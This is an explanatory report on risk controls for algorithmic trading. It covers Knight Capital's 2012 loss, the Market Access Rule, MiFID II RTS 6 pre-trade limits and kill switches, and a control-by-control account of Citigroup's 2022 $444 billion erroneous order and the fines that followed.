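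Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011. After a weekend disaster-recovery test, the same desk kept using the test data when trading opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added a check of the test data to a list, but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate, which stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive hadn't noticed it. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements, and all believed that Knight was in compliance.

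The certificate's wording was a violation, but correct wording wouldn't have saved Knight. The signers were sincere, but they relied on a review of the wrong question. The certificate also did little for accountability, if that was its purpose, because the firm was the only respondent in the SEC's case.

### The same failings since

The SEC called the Knight case its first enforcement action under the rule, but exchanges had already brought cases of their own. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, cites a Nasdaq case against Jefferies from December 2011 and a Chicago Board Options Exchange case against Woodmere Trading from September 2012. Exchanges and FINRA still do much of the enforcement.

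FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists problems the regulator has found at brokers, several of which resemble Knight's. Some firms run several separate control systems and never look at a customer's activity across all of them. Others leave certain types of order out of their price checks, including orders for the closing auction, much as Knight's price cap did not cover orders for the opening auction. Some raise a customer's limit during the day without requiring approval, or without making sure it is lowered again afterwards. Some can't document their annual review, not even with a list of the controls they looked at.

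FINRA doesn't say how common these failings are, so its report can't show whether brokers have improved overall. One case suggests that settlements don't always lead firms to fix their controls. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a firm that had no system for reviewing traders' decisions to override soft blocks. It also set one of its volume controls at 500% of a stock's average daily trading over 20 days. For a stock that averages 1 million shares a day, that control would react only to an order for more than 5 million shares. The firm later cut the figure to 30%, or 300,000 shares for the same stock.

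The firm's predecessor had settled with four self-regulatory bodies in September 2023 over the same two problems. It had told the bodies that it had fixed the problems or was fixing them, but according to the exchange, it had not. The new fine was $85,000, part of a $225,000 total that included a related case.

The 500% limit is an example of formal oversight. Somebody had chosen the number and the software applied it, but it was so high that it would rarely stop an order. Soft blocks can also become a formality if traders get used to dismissing the warnings. FINRA suggests that firms require staff to write down why they released an order, and have a supervisor review those reasons separately. It also recommends testing whether hard blocks trigger, because a firm can't learn this from a list of its controls.

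### Exchanges, futures and the rule in 2026

Several of Knight's failures were in how it tested and installed software. Regulation SCI ("systems compliance and integrity"), which the SEC proposed in March 2013 and adopted in 2014, sets detailed duties in both areas, but it applies mainly to exchanges, clearing agencies and the larger alternative trading systems. WilmerHale pointed out at the time of the Knight settlement that the proposal did not cover brokers in general. A broker's duty to test its code therefore still comes from the Market Access Rule's broad requirement that controls be "reasonably designed".

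In 2023 the SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI to "a broader range of key market participants" (LexBlog, *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules*, 2025). It withdrew this proposal and 13 others on 12 June 2025. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*, the SEC doesn't currently intend to finish any of them and would have to issue a new proposal if it decided to pursue one again.

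The Market Access Rule doesn't apply to futures such as the E-Mini, the contract at the centre of the Flash Crash. The CFTC proposed a detailed equivalent, Regulation AT, in 2015. It would have required risk controls and testing at trading firms, and the industry objected strongly to a provision giving the agency access to firms' source code. In 2020 the CFTC dropped the proposal and adopted three broad principles for futures exchanges. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Exchanges can adapt their controls to their own markets, but they and their members also largely choose the limits.

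For securities, the Market Access Rule and the chief executive's certificate remain in place. PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025) reports that the SEC asked for comments in July 2025 on extending the rule's record-keeping requirements. Enforcement may be changing more than the rule. GRIP's *Enforcement Watch* (2026) reports that the SEC has signalled that it will be less aggressive than before and focus on cases of actual harm and individual wrongdoers. This matters because the rule is meant to prevent harm, and a badly set limit usually causes none until it fails to stop a faulty order.

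### The penalty and the loss

Knight paid a penalty of $12 million, about 2.6% of what it lost. At the average rate of loss over the 45 minutes, it lost that much in about 70 seconds. The loss had already left Knight short of regulatory capital, and by July 2013, three months before the penalty, its parent company had combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

The loss was by far the greater punishment, and it gave any broker that read about it a strong reason to check its own router. But losses discipline firms unreliably. Their size depends on luck as well as on how bad the controls were, and a firm can have a useless limit for years without losing money. Knight's $7.5 million loss in 2011 led only to a narrow repair. A firm also has no reason to count the harm to other investors, such as those who traded at distorted prices in August 2012.

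The main advantage of penalties is that regulators can impose them before a firm has an accident. To work, they would have to be large or likely enough to outweigh the trouble of fixing the controls. An $85,000 fine for problems that a firm had already claimed to be fixing doesn't look like enough.

The SEC also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to examine its software development, router controls and incident response plans. This requirement may have done more than the $12 million penalty. Knight could propose alternatives to the consultant's recommendations, but if they couldn't agree, it had to adopt the recommendations. It needed written approval from SEC staff to dismiss the consultant. Within about six months after the changes were in place, the consultant had to return and report on whether Knight had designed, carried out and enforced them properly.

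## Order limits, live monitoring and kill switches under MiFID II

In the EU, it would now be illegal for a firm to leave its risk limits unconnected to its order software, as Knight did. RTS 6 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2016) requires a trading firm's systems to automatically block or cancel orders that risk breaching the firm's own risk limits. The UK kept RTS 6 after Brexit, so evidence from British firms is relevant too.

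After an error at Citigroup set off the Nordic crash of May 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined how firms run their pre-trade controls. They found that most firms had such controls but practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). ESMA responded with a supervisory briefing in February 2026. The briefing isn't binding, but in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

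### Five checks before an order leaves the firm

Article 15 of RTS 6 requires five kinds of pre-trade control.

- A price collar blocks or cancels orders priced outside a set range. If a share trades at €50 and the collar is 5%, the firm can't bid more than €52.50. The collar must also work over a period of time, because an algorithm could otherwise push the price up by 1% with each order.
- A maximum order value blocks orders worth an unusually large amount of money.
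- A maximum order volume blocks orders for an unusually large number of shares or contracts. An order for 2 million shares at 10 cents is worth only €200,000, but it might be more than the market trades in a week.
- A message limit caps the number of instructions a firm sends to an order book, including changes and cancellations. An algorithm that keeps placing and cancelling the same small order could flood a venue without reaching any limit on value.
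- An execution throttle counts how many times a trading strategy has repeated itself. After a preset number of repeats, it disables the system until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

A throttle might have helped Knight most. Its router averaged about 19,000 trades for each of the 212 customer orders. At its average pace, a throttle set at 100 trades per order would have stopped the router in about 15 seconds.

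ESMA expects a firm to apply all five controls to every instrument it trades by algorithm, and to check every order whatever its size, including the quotes that market makers post. A firm may leave out a control that doesn't suit its strategy if it justifies this in its annual self-assessment. It can't rely only on the trading venue's checks. If it gives clients electronic access to a venue, it must run their orders through its own controls, even if the clients have controls too. Only the firm may change the limits in its controls.

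The five controls aren't mandatory for orders that people enter without an algorithm, even at a firm that also trades by algorithm. ESMA still expects such firms to have some protection against mistaken orders, and encourages them to consider all five. The exemption is odd, because a person can easily mistype an order, for example by adding an extra zero.

### Who may override a limit

Firms must have hard blocks. ESMA doesn't regard a limit as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can release the orders it stops. A trader also can't override a hard block just because somebody else agrees. The firm must first review the limit thoroughly, and risk management and compliance must take part in any change. Where possible, ESMA wants firms to write hard blocks into the algorithm's code so that nobody can enter an order above the limit.

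Traders are kept out of the decision to release a blocked order because they are badly placed to judge whether the block was correct. A trader who has made a mistake usually believes the order is right, and may be eager to release it because a client is waiting while the price moves.

RTS 6 lets a firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. A person therefore still makes the final decision, but the trader who wants the trade can't make it alone. It is less clear how this exception fits with ESMA's briefing, which calls for a review of the limit itself before a trader overrides it. A firm could presumably do both, but this would take time in a fast market.

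Soft blocks are optional, though ESMA strongly recommends them. They have lower thresholds than hard blocks and warn the trader and the monitoring staff before an order goes out. The trader can dismiss the warning, but ESMA recommends that this require active input, such as entering the order's details again. Retyping 10,000,000 gives the trader another chance to notice that it should have been 1,000,000. It won't help a trader who misread the client's instructions, because they will type the same wrong number again.

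Firms may let trading desks, or even individual traders, set their own soft blocks after training them to do so. This is a weakness, because a trader who finds the warnings annoying has a reason to raise the threshold. ESMA partly addresses this by saying that repeated soft blocks should alert monitoring staff, so that someone else learns of warnings a trader keeps dismissing.

### When every slice passes

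Suppose a client wants 100,000 shares at €50, which is €5 million in all. An algorithm splits this parent order into 100 child orders of 1,000 shares, each worth €50,000. The firm's limits are €10 million for a parent order and €200,000 for a child order. (All figures are illustrative.)

If the trader types 1,000,000 shares by mistake, the parent order is worth €50 million, but the algorithm can still split it into child orders of €50,000 that each pass the child limit. ESMA says checking only the child orders does not meet supervisory expectations. It wants three checks, each of which catches a different fault: one on the parent order, one on each child order, and one on the running total of child orders, measured against the size of the parent.

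| Fault | Parent order check | Child order check | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trader adds a zero, so the parent order is €50 million | Blocks it | Passes every €50,000 slice | Passes, because the total matches the mistaken parent order |
| The algorithm fails to split a correct €5 million order | Passes it | Blocks it | Passes, because the total is correct |
| The algorithm splits the order correctly but doesn't stop after 100 slices | Passes it | Passes every slice | Blocks slice 101 |

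The last fault is similar to Knight's. ESMA's reason for the running total is that the executing algorithm could loop. A firm could also check the running total against its own €10 million limit. That would catch the extra zero too, but only after 200 slices had gone out.

Firms also have to decide what to count toward an order limit. Algorithms cancel and replace many of their child orders, so a running total of everything sent would reach the limit and block ordinary trading. It would make more sense to count only the shares already bought and those still on order.

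### Limits that are too generous

These controls do little if the limits are too high. RTS 6 leaves each firm to set its own, and ESMA asks firms to base them on data and to consider what they trade, how liquid and volatile the market is, and how much risk they want to take. A limit of 50,000 shares per order might be sensible for a large bank's stock but useless for the stock of a small company that rarely trades.

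The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, covered ten firms that trade with their own money and reported that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these controls on an internal server, which stopped any order that breached a limit from leaving. But at some firms it wasn't clear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff didn't understand well how they worked. These findings are more favorable than ESMA's, but the FCA's sample was small and consisted of specialists.

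Culley (2023), in *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, interviewed 19 people who worked for or with British firms, including three regulators. The interviewees said little about price collars, throttles and order limits. Culley speculates that firms may already have been used to managing such risks, or may have set the limits so generously that nobody noticed them. The interviews don't show whether either explanation is right.

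ESMA wants firms to record how often each control triggers and to use the figures when they review their limits. This should help, but a limit may never trigger either because it is too high, like the American broker's volume control at 500% of average daily trading, or because the firm's algorithms work well. Comparing the limit with the firm's largest normal orders would help to tell these apart. If the largest normal order is €3 million and the limit is €300 million, the absence of blocks isn't very reassuring.

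### Watching trading as it happens

Orders can pass every check and still cause trouble, for example when an algorithm trades sensible amounts at sensible prices but steadily builds up a position the firm didn't intend. Article 16 of RTS 6 therefore requires people to monitor algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorder whenever the firm is sending orders.

The trader in charge of the algorithm, who should know what it is supposed to do, must monitor its trading live. So must the firm's risk management staff or a separate risk control team. These staff must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. ESMA doesn't regard the head of a trading desk as independent of the traders on it. It also rules out the IT department for this independent role, because IT staff lack the power and procedures to challenge a trader.

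The monitoring system must send an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. It must also warn staff if one of the firm's algorithms triggers a trading halt at a venue. Article 17 of RTS 6 requires the firm to be able to calculate its exposure in real time. The firm must also compare its own records with those of venues and brokers, in real time if they supply the data that fast.

The five-second deadline covers only the alert. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner", which the European Commission explains in the regulation's preamble as acting as soon as possible, with regard to reasonable efficiency and cost. This is realistic, but it lets a firm meet the alert requirement and still be slow to act.

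Some of Culley's interviewees doubted that real-time monitoring was useful. A specialist at a software supplier preferred to review trades the next day, when he could see how the price moved before and after. One manager described his firm's real-time system, which looked only for sudden increases in activity, as "quite a crude surveillance tool". But several of them seem to have been thinking of market manipulation, which firms can reasonably look for the next day. A runaway algorithm has to be stopped while it is trading, and a crude alarm about sudden activity may be just what a firm needs for that. Another manager said his firm had deliberately slowed down some algorithms to avoid stricter requirements, which might also make them easier to supervise, although that wasn't the stated purpose.

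### Which controls act before a person can

The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, says some firms now trade within nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button in response to an expected signal, and much longer to understand an unexpected one.

The malfunctioning algorithm in the SEC's 2010 example sends $6 million of orders every second. If an alert arrives after five seconds, the algorithm has already sent $30 million. If a trader then takes 30 seconds to read the alert, decide that something is wrong and stop the algorithm, the total reaches $210 million. An automatic $2 million limit on total orders would stop it after a third of a second.

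The price collar, the order and message limits, the throttle and the running total can all act before anybody knows there is a problem, unlike live monitoring or a kill switch that a person has to press. With a soft block, the software waits for a person to answer, which suits a trader entering one large order. For a fast algorithm, a soft block is useful mainly for alerting the monitoring staff that orders are nearing a hard limit.

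Human monitoring is better suited to problems that develop over minutes, such as an algorithm that keeps losing money or reacts to a faulty news feed. It can also deal with faults nobody anticipated when setting the limits. But the automatic limits have to keep the damage small until people can work out what is happening.

### What the kill switch does

Under Article 12 of RTS 6, a firm must be able to cancel its unexecuted orders immediately at every venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, which lets it cancel a faulty algorithm's orders without cancelling all the others.

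ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm to use a mixture of switches and procedures rather than a single switch, since many firms run separate systems for different markets. But one decision must be enough to withdraw all the firm's orders, or any part of them, at once. A firm would not meet this requirement if an engineer had to persuade the heads of four trading desks to cancel their own orders.

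RTS 6 requires a firm to have a policy for using its kill switch but doesn't specify who controls it. Compliance staff must either have direct access to the switch or be able to contact the people who do at all times. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and large investment firms, expects a firm to assign ownership of its kill-switch controls (PRA (2018)). The best owner isn't obvious. A trader knows the algorithm but may not want to give up a profitable strategy or admit a mistake. Compliance staff have less reason to hesitate, but one senior manager told Culley that very few people outside trading and development understood what each algorithm did, even in basic terms.

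A kill switch cancels outstanding orders but doesn't undo trades. If an algorithm has ordered a million shares at €50 and bought 600,000 when somebody presses the switch, the firm cancels the other 400,000 but still owns €30 million of shares. A 5% fall would cost it €1.5 million. Selling the shares is a separate decision, and selling quickly may push the price down further. At Knight, a kill switch would not have removed the billions of dollars of positions that had already built up.

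Cancelling existing orders does not necessarily stop an algorithm from sending new ones. RTS 6 separately requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm and managing the orders and positions that remain. The PRA defines a kill switch more broadly, as FinanceFeeds' *Kill switch controls, latency assessments, dedicated algorithmic trading policy* describes. It expects both manual and automated controls that stop trading or cut off a user's access, with a person needed to restart. The firm must decide in advance what happens to outstanding orders and check how fast the switch works.

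Kill switches at American exchanges also differ in what they do. The one described in Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*, for a futures exchange, rejects all new orders and can also cancel open ones. Only the exchange's trade desk can reset it, although the block also ends if the exchange's system restarts for the next trading session. Nasdaq offers one that automatically shuts off a firm's connections and cancels its open orders once the firm's trades exceed a limit set by the firm. Open orders can also count towards that limit. This kill switch is effectively another automatic limit, and it avoids the delay of a human decision.

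Using a kill switch can also do harm. A market maker that has just bought €20 million of shares may have orders waiting to sell futures, which would protect it if the market fell. If it cancels all its orders, it keeps the shares but loses that protection. Other investors also lose its quotes, which can be serious if many firms withdraw at once, as on 6 May 2010. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down without causing disorder, and ESMA recommends gradual procedures for the same reason. Even so, the harm from using the switch is immediate and fairly certain, which gives people a reason to wait.

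### How often firms use it

There seem to be no public figures on how often European or British firms use their kill functionality. RTS 6 requires firms to tell their regulator about serious breaches of IT security, but not about their use of kill functionality. The FCA's published findings on its ten firms don't mention kill functionality.

Culley's interviews are the closest thing to evidence. Several people said their firms had a kill switch, but nobody described using one. Culley infers that perhaps none of them had ever needed to, even in a test, though he adds that worries about reputation may have kept them quiet. One expert said firms were moving towards earlier human intervention. Another interviewee said his firm had no kill switch as such because it didn't trade with its own money. If the firm traded by algorithm, that is a weak justification, since Article 12 explicitly covers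 clients' orders.

Markets Media's *Futures Industry Responds CFTC Concept Release* reports an older American futures industry survey in which every brokerage firm that answered had a kill switch or some other way to stop orders. The survey doesn't show that the switches work, or that anybody would use them in time. The AFM includes failure of the kill functionality among the problems it raises when discussing algorithm incidents, so it doesn't assume the switches will always work.

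If firms rarely use their kill switches, the automatic limits may be stopping most faults early, or staff may be noticing faults too late or be reluctant to act. Without records of actual use, there is no good way to tell which, and the fact that every firm has a kill switch doesn't show that oversight is effective. Giving regulators the switch probably wouldn't help, since one regulator told Culley that he didn't believe they would spot a problem quickly enough to react.

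Regulators could learn a lot by asking firms to report each use of the kill switch, including when the first alert came and when the last order was cancelled. They would also need to know when staff considered using it and decided not to. Culley proposes that software suppliers run market-wide simulations with the firms that use their systems. These drills could show how long people take to reach a decision when several firms have a problem at once.

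## Citigroup's $444 billion order, control by control

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. The error caused that day's crash in Nordic shares and led to ESMA's later review. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the order's progress almost minute by minute. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also covers four years of earlier warnings and smaller accidents at the firm. Citigroup settled without disputing the FCA's findings.

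### The wrong box

It was a public holiday in the UK, but most European exchanges were open. A client wanted to sell futures on the MSCI World, an index of shares in many countries, and the trade would leave Citigroup exposed if prices fell. The trader planned to offset part of that risk by selling a basket of the European shares in the index.

A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets wasn't working that morning, so at 08:54 the trader entered the order directly in PTE, the desk's order system. PTE had separate boxes for a basket's value in dollars and its number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the order was more than 7,600 times too large. It covered 349 stocks in 13 countries.

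The trader then checked the size of the order in a field that multiplies the number of units by the index's last closing price. The data feed that supplies the price was down, so the software used a price of -1. The field displayed -58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader looked only at this one and clicked "Execute". A blank field would have been safer, because the trader would have had to look for the value somewhere else.

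### One button for hundreds of warnings

At 08:56 a pop-up box showed 711 warnings in a single list, 18 lines at a time, so reading them all meant going through 40 screens. According to the PRA, 65 were about hard blocks and the rest about soft blocks. The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling down.

The most useful warning was at the bottom of the list. The order triggered the desk's soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million in total. But the missing market data affected this warning too, so its message was that the basket's value could not be found.

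PTE's hard blocks still cancelled 58 of the 349 stock orders, removing $248 billion, because each exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. A second box then showed the total value of the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to give final confirmation.

The trader took at most 40 seconds to deal with both boxes. Reading 711 lines at one per second would have taken almost 12 minutes, so the long list was never likely to work as a check. The final box's failure is harder to explain by bad design alone, because the box was short and displayed a figure more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The trader, whom the PRA calls experienced, had the information and the power to stop the order, and did not want to sell $196 billion of shares. But they had already checked the size once and seen the number they expected.

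Habit probably played a part. In November 2020 another order on the same desk had gone wrong after a trader closed the same kind of pop-up warning. That trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, an article by the law firm Linklaters, raises the possibility that the interface trained traders to click through warnings. Citigroup's internal auditors had also reported in August 2020 that nobody was checking whether overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate. Their report covered other equity desks, but this desk used PTE too.

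ESMA later advised that traders should re-enter an order's details before overriding a soft block. This would have helped only if the software had required the right detail, such as the order's total value in dollars. The trader would then have typed 58,000,000, which the software could have compared with $196 billion. If the software had required the quantity instead, the trader would probably have typed 58,000,000 again, and it would have matched.

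### Fourteen minutes of selling

The 291 orders went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's system for executing trades by algorithm. It rejected seven of them, worth $7 billion, because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. The trader had chosen an algorithm that sells in small slices over the day, in proportion to how much of each stock usually trades at that time. The algorithm began selling the remaining $189 billion at 08:56:40.

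As the algorithm sold, four automatic controls in CitiSmart suspended 242 of the 284 orders. Most of the suspensions, apparently 234, came from a limit on how fast orders were going out, which therefore did much to contain the error even though the mistake was in the size of the order. Another eight came from a control that suspends an order if the stock's price has moved too far since the order arrived.

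The FCA's figures for each stage are as follows.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered in PTE | 349 | $444 billion | The trader |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion | Automatic limits |
| Confirmed and sent on | 291 | $196 billion | The trader |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion | Software, because of missing data and closed markets |
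| Suspended during execution | 242 | $163 billion | Automatic limits |
| Left live until cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion | The trader, who cancelled them |
| Sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion | The algorithm |

(The suspended, live and sold amounts add up to $189 billion, so the $24.6 billion presumably leaves out shares that the algorithm had already sold.)

The $1.4 billion was about 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. On Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges, turnover during the fall was about five times the average, according to Bloomberg's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* (2022). Fortune (2022) put the temporary loss in market value across Europe at €300 billion. The exchange saw no reason to cancel the trades, so they stood, and Citigroup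 lost $48 million.

The two British regulators say only that the sales coincided with the fall, but BaFin, the German regulator, said that failures in Citigroup's controls led to a flash crash, as Banking Dive reported. The timing and the size of the sales make this very likely, although thin trading on a public holiday probably made the fall worse.

### The people who were watching

The firm had two teams whose duties that morning included watching for orders like this one, but neither alerted the trader.

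The Algorithmic Service Desk normally monitored orders that Citigroup's own traders sent through CitiSmart. It had been short-staffed for a year because the firm couldn't fill a vacancy. Its staff were on planned leave on 2 May, and at 08:48, six minutes before the trader typed the order, they handed over monitoring to a desk that usually looked after clients' orders. One member of that desk was responsible for watching the screen.

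Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, CitiSmart generated 284 alerts, one for each incoming order, because each was worth more than $25 million. The alerts didn't hold back any orders, but they did show that all of them came from one desk and one trader. Nobody on the covering desk passed the alerts on or reported the many suspensions that followed. As the market fell, the desk's staff answered clients' questions, telephoned other trading desks and read newswires to find out what was going on. They learned from a senior manager that Citigroup was involved, after the trader had cancelled the order.

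These staff had enough information and time to intervene, and a call to the trader at 08:57 could have stopped nearly all the selling. But they were doing an unfamiliar job on top of their own, and they assumed the cause of the fall was elsewhere. Training might have helped. An alert that added up the orders might have helped too, because one message about $189 billion from a single trader is harder to overlook than 284 messages about individual stocks.

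Citigroup had set up the other team in 2018 to meet the regulatory requirement for independent real-time monitoring. Its system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team saw eight, which covered a small part of the value. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, which was 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

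The software produced its alerts about as fast as RTS 6 requires, but the filter and the people then delayed the response. For this order, at least, the independent monitoring was oversight in form only.

The trader discovered the mistake while checking that a junior colleague had correctly booked a placeholder for the client's trade. When the trader opened the firm's risk system at 09:07, they expected to see a $1.075 billion bet on a rise in shares. Instead, the system showed an $800 million bet on a fall, concentrated in Europe and growing rapidly. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

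The trader knew what the position should have been, which helped in spotting the error, and the monitoring staff did not. ESMA has good reason to distrust traders' judgment of their own blocked orders, and this one confirmed a huge mistake twice. But the same trader recognised it almost immediately when a different system showed the information in a different form. Routinely comparing each desk's actual position with its expected one might therefore be more effective than adding another confirmation box.

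Cancelling the order took three and a half minutes after the trader opened the risk system. At the average pace of selling, the firm sold about $350 million of shares in that time. Neither notice describes anyone using the firm's kill functionality. In June 2018, the firm's auditors had warned that weaknesses in its electronic trading could leave it unable to monitor effectively when someone activated a kill switch.

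### How much each control stopped

Automatic limits stopped $411 billion, or 93% of the order. The two confirmation boxes did not lead the trader to stop any of it, and the monitoring teams did not stop any either. A person ended the remaining sales more than ten minutes after they began.

The 93% figure makes the limits look more effective than they were. After them, and after the $7 billion that CitiSmart couldn't accept, about $26 billion of orders could still trade, roughly 450 times the intended amount. The algorithm's slow schedule did more than any of the limits to keep actual sales down to $1.4 billion, because it gave the trader time to notice the mistake. Nobody had designed the schedule as a protection against mistakes, and if the trader had chosen to sell everything immediately, noticing at 09:07 would have been far too late.

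Even with the slow schedule, the index had fallen by just over 4% before anyone at Citigroup knew why. The trader's intervention stopped the firm from selling billions of dollars more, but it couldn't protect investors who had sold at the low prices.

The 2 May order can't show how often human confirmation works, because regulators investigate orders that reach the market and do damage, after confirmation has failed. If a trader reads a warning, notices an extra zero and clicks "Cancel all", there is usually no public record. The circumstances were also unusual, with a public holiday, an unavailable tool, a missing data feed and an absent monitoring desk all on one morning.

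An earlier accident at Citigroup gives a little more reason to doubt its monitoring. In May 2021 a software bug switched off a check for duplicate orders, and the firm sent about 600 orders a second for one stock to an exchange. Its monitoring staff received no warning, because the bug had disabled the control that would have produced one. The exchange noticed the problem at 14:27, and the firm's technology staff stopped the orders by 14:45, after more than a million had gone out. As in the later accident, a person ended the trouble, but nobody on the firm's monitoring teams had discovered it. Two accidents at one firm are still a poor basis for judging the industry.

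### The limits were human choices

People had also made several poor decisions about what the automated controls would check and at what level.

The European version of PTE, which the London desk used, lacked the most important control, a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013. By 2022 its limit was $4 billion, so it would have cancelled the whole $444 billion order. London had only the $100 million soft block, which the trader dismissed along with the other alerts.

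London instead relied on limits for each stock. With 349 stocks in the basket, a $2 billion ceiling on each allowed a total order of up to $698 billion. If the trader's order had been spread evenly, each stock would have accounted for about $1.3 billion and the ceiling would have blocked nothing. It blocked as much as it did only because a few dozen large companies make up much of the index.

Another hard block rejected any order larger than 95% of the number of shares that normally trade in a day. It applied to orders sent straight to market but not to those sent through CitiSmart's algorithms, which had only a soft block at 30%. The FCA found that the 95% limit would also have stopped every order in the basket.

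CitiSmart's price control originally suspended orders in a stock once its price had moved 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, the electronic execution desk, which would later cover for the absent monitoring staff, raised the threshold to 15%. For a share priced at €50, the algorithm could now keep selling down to €42.50 instead of stopping at €47.50. The change was reasonable at the time, because ordinary price swings would otherwise have kept interrupting correct orders, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The PRA concluded that a 5% threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold.

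Temporary changes like these need an end date. A firm could restore the old threshold automatically after, say, three months unless somebody renews the change and gives a reason. Nobody notices when a control stays too loose, but traders would soon complain if a forgotten renewal left it too strict.

Control over limits was also weak elsewhere in the firm. Traders on another desk didn't know that the firm's policy required committee approval to change a maximum order value, and they changed it about 985 times without approval between January 2020 and February 2021, including 31 increases.

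The PRA criticised Citigroup's controls repeatedly from 2018 onwards, and in August 2020 it wrote to firms to stress the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. In March 2021 Citigroup assessed itself against the letter's 11 points, found weaknesses on every one and listed 59 things to fix. By the end of May 2022 it had resolved most of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had identified, but there was still no basket limit in London on the morning of the accident.

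Within 11 days of the accident, Citigroup had added a $4 billion basket limit and the 95% volume limit, cut the ceiling for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price threshold to 5%. These changes would stop a repeat of the same order but might not stop a smaller mistake. A basket of $1.4 billion, the amount actually sold, would pass the new basket limit, and only the limits on individual stocks might catch it.

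### The fines

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, a total of £61.6 million after each took off 30% for settling. The FCA started its calculation from the £480.8 million that the relevant desks had earned over the nine years without a basket limit, rather than from the 14 minutes of selling. It counted those years from May 2013, when New York got its limit.

BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) records a further fine of €12.975 million on the group's German unit for inadequate limits. Sims and Huebner, reporting for Reuters, linked the fine to the same order and quoted Citigroup's description of the matter as "an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes". The description is accurate about the trader but omits the missing and badly set limits for which the regulators fined the firm.

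At the exchange rates in their report, the three fines came to about $92 million, nearly twice what Citigroup lost on the trades. Knight's penalty was less than 3% of its loss. Fines as large as Citigroup's give a firm a clear reason to pay for a basket limit. But the PRA had already fined several Citigroup companies, including the London broker-dealer, £43.9 million in November 2019 for failures in their systems and controls.

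## Testing, sign-off and self-assessment of trading algorithms

The accidents at Knight and Citigroup had causes that dated back years. Knight moved a counter in its router's code in 2005 without retesting the function that relied on it. Citigroup loosened a price threshold in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. In RTS 6, the European Commission also requires people to examine an algorithm before it trades, when it changes materially and once a year. During these reviews, people have time to understand the software because they don't have to keep pace with it. It is harder to tell whether they use that time to learn how the algorithm behaves or mainly to produce documents.

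### From test to launch

A firm must test an algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems. The tests should ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, follows the rules and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading. The algorithm must also keep working when the market is stressed, and staff must be able to switch it off in those conditions if necessary. A narrower conformance test checks that the algorithm works properly with the trading venue's systems, for example that it reads the venue's price data correctly.

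A person designated by senior management must then authorise the launch. Before the launch, the firm also sets limits on the number of securities the algorithm may trade, the number of venues it may use, the size of its positions, and the price, value and number of its orders. A new algorithm might start with three companies' shares on one exchange and a maximum position of €100,000 (illustrative figures), so that a fault the tests missed would do little damage.

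Knight's accident suggests that these launch limits may be more useful than the tests. The faulty router would probably have passed a conformance test, because each of its orders was valid on its own. Testing the new code separately would not have revealed that a technician had failed to install it on one of the eight live servers. But a firm that launched with a few stocks and a low position limit could have lost only a small fraction of what Knight lost, if its software enforced the limits.

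RTS 6 also requires a person designated by senior management to review each material change to the live systems before it is made. The firm must record what changed, when, who changed it and who approved it. It must also tell the traders in charge, compliance staff and risk managers about changes to what its systems do.

ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting after they change an algorithm's decision rules or a risk threshold, use the algorithm in a new market, or replace a data feed. Under that advice, Citigroup would have had reason to retest after loosening its price threshold, though a test in the volatile markets of March 2020 might well have supported the change.

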